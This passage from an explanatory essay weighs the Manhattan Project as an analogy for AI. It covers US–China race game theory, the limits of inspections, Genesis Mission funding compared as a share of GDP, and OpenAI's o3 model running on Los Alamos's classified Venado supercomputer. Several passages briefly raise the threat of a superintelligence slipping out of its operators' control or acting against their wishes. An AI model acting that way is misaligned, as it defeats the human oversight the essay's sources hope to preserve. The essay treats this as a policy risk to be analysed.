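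Sabotage has a precedent in the Allied raids on the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany's reactor research, but the Allies were already at war with Germany and did not have to fear nuclear retaliation. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a modern AI programme, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres over work that looks harmless. They also expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive attack less likely. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders might do so again if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

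The success of the Commission's proposal depends heavily on how a crash programme could be sabotaged. The programme might spend billions and never finish if hackers could sabotage it cheaply. If sabotage required missiles, Chinese leaders would first have to decide whether to start a war over the programme, and it might well finish.

### Whether American policy could start the race

Rendall and colleagues add that the United States could lose a race, an obvious danger that supporters of racing seldom dwell on. They also argue that American talk of a race could bring one about, because if China is not already racing, it may feel compelled to start.

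Chan's account of the Chinese chip industry gives this some support, because it shows Chinese leaders answering American pressure with a crash programme of their own. China had long wanted to make its own advanced chips, but he says that American restrictions, above all the export controls of 2022 and 2023, greatly intensified the effort, which he now calls "Manhattan Project-like". The controls also slowed Chinese AI in the short term, so they were not simply a mistake.

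Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on AI safety and share the results, even without a treaty, instead of racing. No government gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States gave the Soviet Union information during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but inexact, because a method that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful.

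### Two models of the choice

Some supporters of racing accept most of these dangers and reply that a race will happen anyway, because each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which both sides do best if both hold back, but each holds back only if it expects the other to. Simple numbers show the difference. Here is what each outcome is worth to one country in a trust dilemma, where a higher number is better:

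| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average, or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice if 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means *p* is greater than one half, so a country that thinks its rival will probably hold back should hold back too.

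Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes racing alone the best outcome. Restraint is then worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*. Racing is worth 1 more whatever *p* is, so no amount of trust makes restraint worthwhile. Both countries race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint.

Whether joint restraint or racing alone gets the 4 depends mainly on what would happen to a country that raced unopposed. Winning might well look better than an agreement if the country could keep control of its superintelligence and avoid a war, but winning is worth less if it would probably lose control or provoke an attack. If racing alone is worth only 2, restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above one third. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that the more dangerous a race is, the less certain each side needs to be that the other will hold back.

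Kuiken may prefer an American lead because he thinks winning would be better than an agreement, or simply because he doubts that China would keep an agreement. Better inspections would resolve that doubt, but someone who thinks winning is better would need persuading that the winner would be in danger too.

Governments may have good reason for doubt. In another example, Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If the leaders regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would lead them not to build it.

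Inspections could help even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided they revealed cheating early enough for the other side to respond. If one country broke the agreement, its rival would start racing too. Both would then get 2, down from 3, and the cheater would miss out on the 4 for racing alone.

Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections. They explain that arms control often fails because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating also exposes military secrets. They expect monitoring of a superintelligence project to avoid this problem, since the project would need huge data centres, which satellites can see and governments could keep separate from other military computing. Whistleblowers and outside auditors could provide further checks.

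This was easier to believe in 2024. Companies now build data centres on that scale to serve ordinary customers, so a satellite picture of one reveals little about what its owners are training. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms could make inspection harder, and Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If AI can rapidly improve itself, a country that cheats might also win before anyone reacts. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note from 2 December 2026, treats that possibility as central to the American debate over technology controls.

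After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Neither statement mentions inspections. Katzke and Futerman regard a public promise as a weak commitment when a state believes its survival is at stake.

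## How Los Alamos and the Department of Energy apply the analogy to their own AI work

### Wright's second Manhattan Project

Chris Wright had been energy secretary for three weeks when he visited Los Alamos on 24 February 2025. Standing outside Oppenheimer's old house, he told reporters that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". According to Laskey's *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’*, he reasoned that the original project had beaten America's enemies to a nuclear weapon, ended one war and prepared the country to win the next, and that coming second in AI would be "equally harrowing". Four days later, at Oak Ridge, he said the words that WPLN used as its title, *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*. The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary* reports that he later called the AI race "the second Manhattan project" in a post on X.

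Wright concluded that the national laboratories must work at high speed and that the country needs more energy. At Oak Ridge he announced that his department would promote nuclear power there, mainly to run AI. In a statement the same day, published in the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025), he said the country must first "unleash our energy dominance" to win the race. The history of the Manhattan Project supports his point about speed but gives less support to his talk of a race, since Germany had dropped out of the original one early.

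President Trump made the comparison official on 24 November 2025, when he signed the order that created the Genesis Mission. In that order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), he called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He also traced the Department of Energy and its laboratories back to the project, so officials are claiming a historical link to it as well as a similarity.

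The Commission had asked for a programme to acquire AGI, but the Genesis Mission is for using AI in science. The department was to connect its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, where researchers could train models on the data and have AI agents test hypotheses and automate experiments. Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. In October 2026 the department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence (SI)" for science, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The new term suggests something more ambitious than the programme, which applies AI to particular scientific problems.

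### How the money compares

Trump's order did not specify an amount of money and made the work depend on funding from Congress. The Department of Energy started with $320 million, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote in April 2026 after visiting Los Alamos. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) listed commitments from more than 15 agencies, without saying how much they would spend each year or how much of the money was new. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that over $250 million for the first research awards came from the department's own budget.

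Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 0.4% of GDP. American GDP is now a little over $30 trillion. The table uses $30 trillion, 0.4% of which is $120 billion. Its last row is Kyle Chan's total for the 2026 spending plans of four American technology companies.

| | Amount | Share of today's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled to today's economy | $120 billion | 0.4% |
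| All federal commitments to Genesis, if agencies spent them in one year | $5 billion | 0.02% |
| Senate committee's proposed limit for the department's Genesis work in 2027 | $0.47 billion | 0.002% |
| Four technology companies in 2026 | $650 billion | 2.2% |

Even if the agencies spent all $5 billion in a single year, that would be about a twenty-fourth of the Manhattan Project's peak spending as a share of GDP. The gap is smaller when adjusting only for inflation. The whole Manhattan Project cost $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $34 billion now, so the Genesis commitments come to about a seventh of that. But share of GDP is the better test of a claim about urgency, since it measures how much of its resources a country is prepared to give up.

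Congress has not treated the programme as urgent. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, reports that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee proposed at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, an amount the four technology companies planned to spend about every six hours. The department is working at last year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December 2026. Darío Gil, who directs the programme, told Wilkinson, "We are limited by funding". Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, says Gil has also denied reports that his office is diverting money from other research.

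A defender of the comparison could reply that Los Alamos received only 4% of the Manhattan Project's money, and that Genesis likewise pays for the science while AI companies pay for the modern equivalents of Oak Ridge and Hanford. As a share of GDP, the companies' planned spending is about five times the Manhattan Project's peak. They have also promised Genesis $2.5 billion in computing time, access to models and other help. But unlike Groves's contractors, they build for their own customers and choose what to give the government.

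The claim that Genesis is comparable to the Manhattan Project in ambition is easier to accept. Officials want to double the productivity of American research within a decade, which could have enormous effects. But Groves had one task and about three years, whereas the White House listed 18 challenges in July, ranging from childhood cancer and the electricity grid to parts for nuclear weapons, and Gil calls Genesis "a decade-long endeavor". The programme therefore looks more like the federal energy research that Stine studied.

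### OpenAI's model on a weapons computer

Los Alamos began working with AI companies before Genesis. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game* describes a first partnership with OpenAI, on bioscience, in 2024. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced a broader one. OpenAI would install its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the Venado supercomputer. The laboratory would then move Venado to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two nuclear weapons laboratories. About 15,000 scientists at the three sites planned to use the models, according to The Decoder.

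Los Alamos keeps its classified computers off the public internet, so it could not use OpenAI's models remotely, as most customers do. OpenAI had to bring the model weights to the laboratory. Vox reported that company representatives arrived in May 2025 with armed guards, carrying the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases. By 28 August the laboratory had Venado on the classified network and o3 running. During the war the army guarded government secrets at Los Alamos, and the laboratory now also holds a private company's trade secret.

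Venado has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processors for AI and scientific computing, and was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer when o3 went into service. In its first year, scientists used it to study materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the electricity grid. Los Alamos National Laboratory said that after the move they would study how plutonium ages, work on safeguards against biological threats and do other security research. People type their questions at their desks, much as they would with any chatbot. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at the laboratory, told Keating that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it".

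Much of this work exists because the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. The laboratory uses simulations and records from the more than 1,000 earlier tests to check that ageing weapons would still work. Grider described giving a simulated weapon "the disease that we want" and blowing it up a thousand different ways. Mike Lang, who directs the National Security AI Office at Los Alamos, also hopes AI will help to improve the weapons, for example with cheaper parts or explosives that don't go off when dropped. None of these uses involves a model in decisions to launch weapons. Neither the laboratory's announcements nor Keating's report identifies a weapons problem that o3 solved, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has contributed.

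Moving Venado cut off several unclassified research projects. To make up for this, the laboratory has ordered two new machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Keating expected both in the summer of 2026, but the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which oversees the weapons laboratories, scheduled a first server for testing that summer and full deployment for 2027 and 2028. Some scientists who lost access to Venado may therefore wait two years or more for a replacement.

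OpenAI is no longer the only AI company involved with the department. Los Alamos staff took part in a one-day trial of AI models in February 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* names both OpenAI and Anthropic as participants. By October 2026, those two companies, Google, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD were among the donors to a Genesis consortium, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Los Alamos and Sandia between them lead 13 Genesis projects in fields including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, Horwath (2026) reported in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*.

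### What the laboratory's staff make of the comparison

Staff at Los Alamos can also compare AI with the laboratory's earlier computers, which makes it seem more familiar. In 1943 human "computers", many of them wives of the scientists, did the bomb project's calculations on desk calculators that kept breaking down. That autumn the physicists Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman gave them and a set of IBM punch-card machines the same complex problem. The people kept pace for two days but then tired, and the laboratory accepted that the machines were better.

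Scientists told Keating that they like AI for much the same reason, which is that it does more work than a person, faster and without breaks. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator, said, "It's just more math." But the punch-card machines only did sums that people had worked out how to do, while researchers now ask AI to propose hypotheses and new materials. Jason Pruet, Lang's predecessor at the AI office, used to think of AI as one more valuable tool but changed his mind. In *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), he said that nobody can predict what a model could do with ten times as much computing power. The 1943 contest is a good precedent for AI's speed but not for this uncertainty about its future abilities.

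Lang's view of the Manhattan Project is nearly the opposite of Wright's. He told Keating that it was a mistake to describe AI as a weapon, or its development as an arms race in which China takes Germany's place. He would keep the comparison to how the project worked, with scientists from many fields pursuing one goal. This describes wartime Los Alamos accurately, since the implosion bomb needed chemists and explosives experts as well as physicists, but it would also describe almost any large scientific project. Genesis only partly fits the description because it has 18 challenges rather than one goal.

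Geoff Fairchild, the AI office's deputy director, said that only a handful of people understood nuclear energy in its early days and that governments could control uranium and plutonium, whereas "everybody knows what's going on" in AI and much of it is open source. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast. The chain reaction was no secret by 1939, and AI companies guard the weights of many of their best models, as OpenAI did when it brought weights to Los Alamos. But copying AI software doesn't require a rare material such as uranium.

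Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division, said that for the first time on a really large scale the laboratory is "not in a leadership role". Government scientists designed the first bombs, and for decades afterwards military needs often shaped new technology before businesses found uses for it. With AI, the laboratory is adapting a product that a company developed for the public. Hagberg's remark is hard to reconcile with "Manhattan Project 2". Wright can ask the national laboratories to work faster, but the most advanced models come from companies that do not report to him.

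Others at the laboratory compared people who fear an AI catastrophe with the wartime physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere. They seem to have meant it as reassurance, since the atmosphere did not burn. But those physicists did a calculation before the test, and nobody has a comparable one for AI. If the comparison is a good one, people at the laboratory should be discussing the risk, but Fairchild told Keating that he has no "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe, and that he didn't think he had ever discussed the subject with colleagues.

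Pruet prefers a precedent from just after the war. Vannevar Bush, a leading figure behind the Manhattan Project, argued for permanent government support of science so that the frontiers of knowledge would be open to everyone. Universities could not afford the giant machines that nuclear physics required, so the Atomic Energy Commission, a forerunner of the Department of Energy, paid for facilities like the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center. Pruet sees the same need in AI. In early 2025 a typical university had 50 or 100 specialised AI processors, while Venado had about 2,500, and the laboratory was giving outside researchers access to it. He accepts that the government has to work with companies because they are "so far ahead", but warns that leaving everything to them could produce a very different country.

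This version of the analogy addresses a real shortage with a remedy that worked before. It also moves away from treating AI as a race. Five weeks after Wright's visit, Pruet said he was "increasingly uncomfortable" with the arms-race view, although he expected AI to give some countries strategic and perhaps decisive advantages. He thought managing the risks might require new international agreements. But by August his main example, a machine he had praised for opening research to universities, was on a classified network, as the laboratory had always planned. Whether Vision can restore that access depends on how much time outside researchers get on it.

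### Objections to the partnership

The AI safety researcher van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, thought more people should know how closely the American military is adopting advanced AI. He concluded from Keating's interviews that at least some of the staff "do not seem concerned with catastrophic AI risk", though he was unsure what this implied. A few interviews cannot establish what 18,000 employees believe, but two of the people who dismissed the danger or did not discuss it hold senior posts. Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, told Vox that outsiders "think we're building Skynet", the superintelligent system in the *Terminator* films, and said they were wrong.

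Secrecy makes the staff's lack of concern more troubling, because few outsiders can check how well o3 performs on weapons problems or whether people who have quickly come to depend on it notice its mistakes. There are also local objections to the plan federal officials have adopted to expand the laboratory, which includes another supercomputing complex. Critics say the plan neglects the site's electricity and water use and the hazardous waste from making plutonium cores for bombs. The laboratory shows visitors its cancer research, but critics point out that most of its budget goes to weapons.

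When Los Alamos first worked with OpenAI in 2024, it said that AI is a tool and that the threat comes from people. That is a reasonable reply to concerns about misuse, and the laboratory says it has worked with OpenAI on making models safer. But that reply does not address the fear that an AI system might act against its operators' wishes. In a note published with Pruet's interview, the laboratory acknowledges a "doomsday scenario" in which AI becomes more powerful than humans, but considers lost jobs, breaches of privacy and threats to security far more likely in the near term. It says it invested heavily in AI partly to help prevent harm from all these risks.

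Los Alamos staff argue that as long as the United States has nuclear weapons, someone must make sure they work. Webster told Keating, "We build them not to do something stupid." Better simulation can also make it easier to do without test explosions. These arguments will not persuade people who want the United States to give up nuclear weapons, but their objections to Los Alamos long predate its contract with OpenAI.
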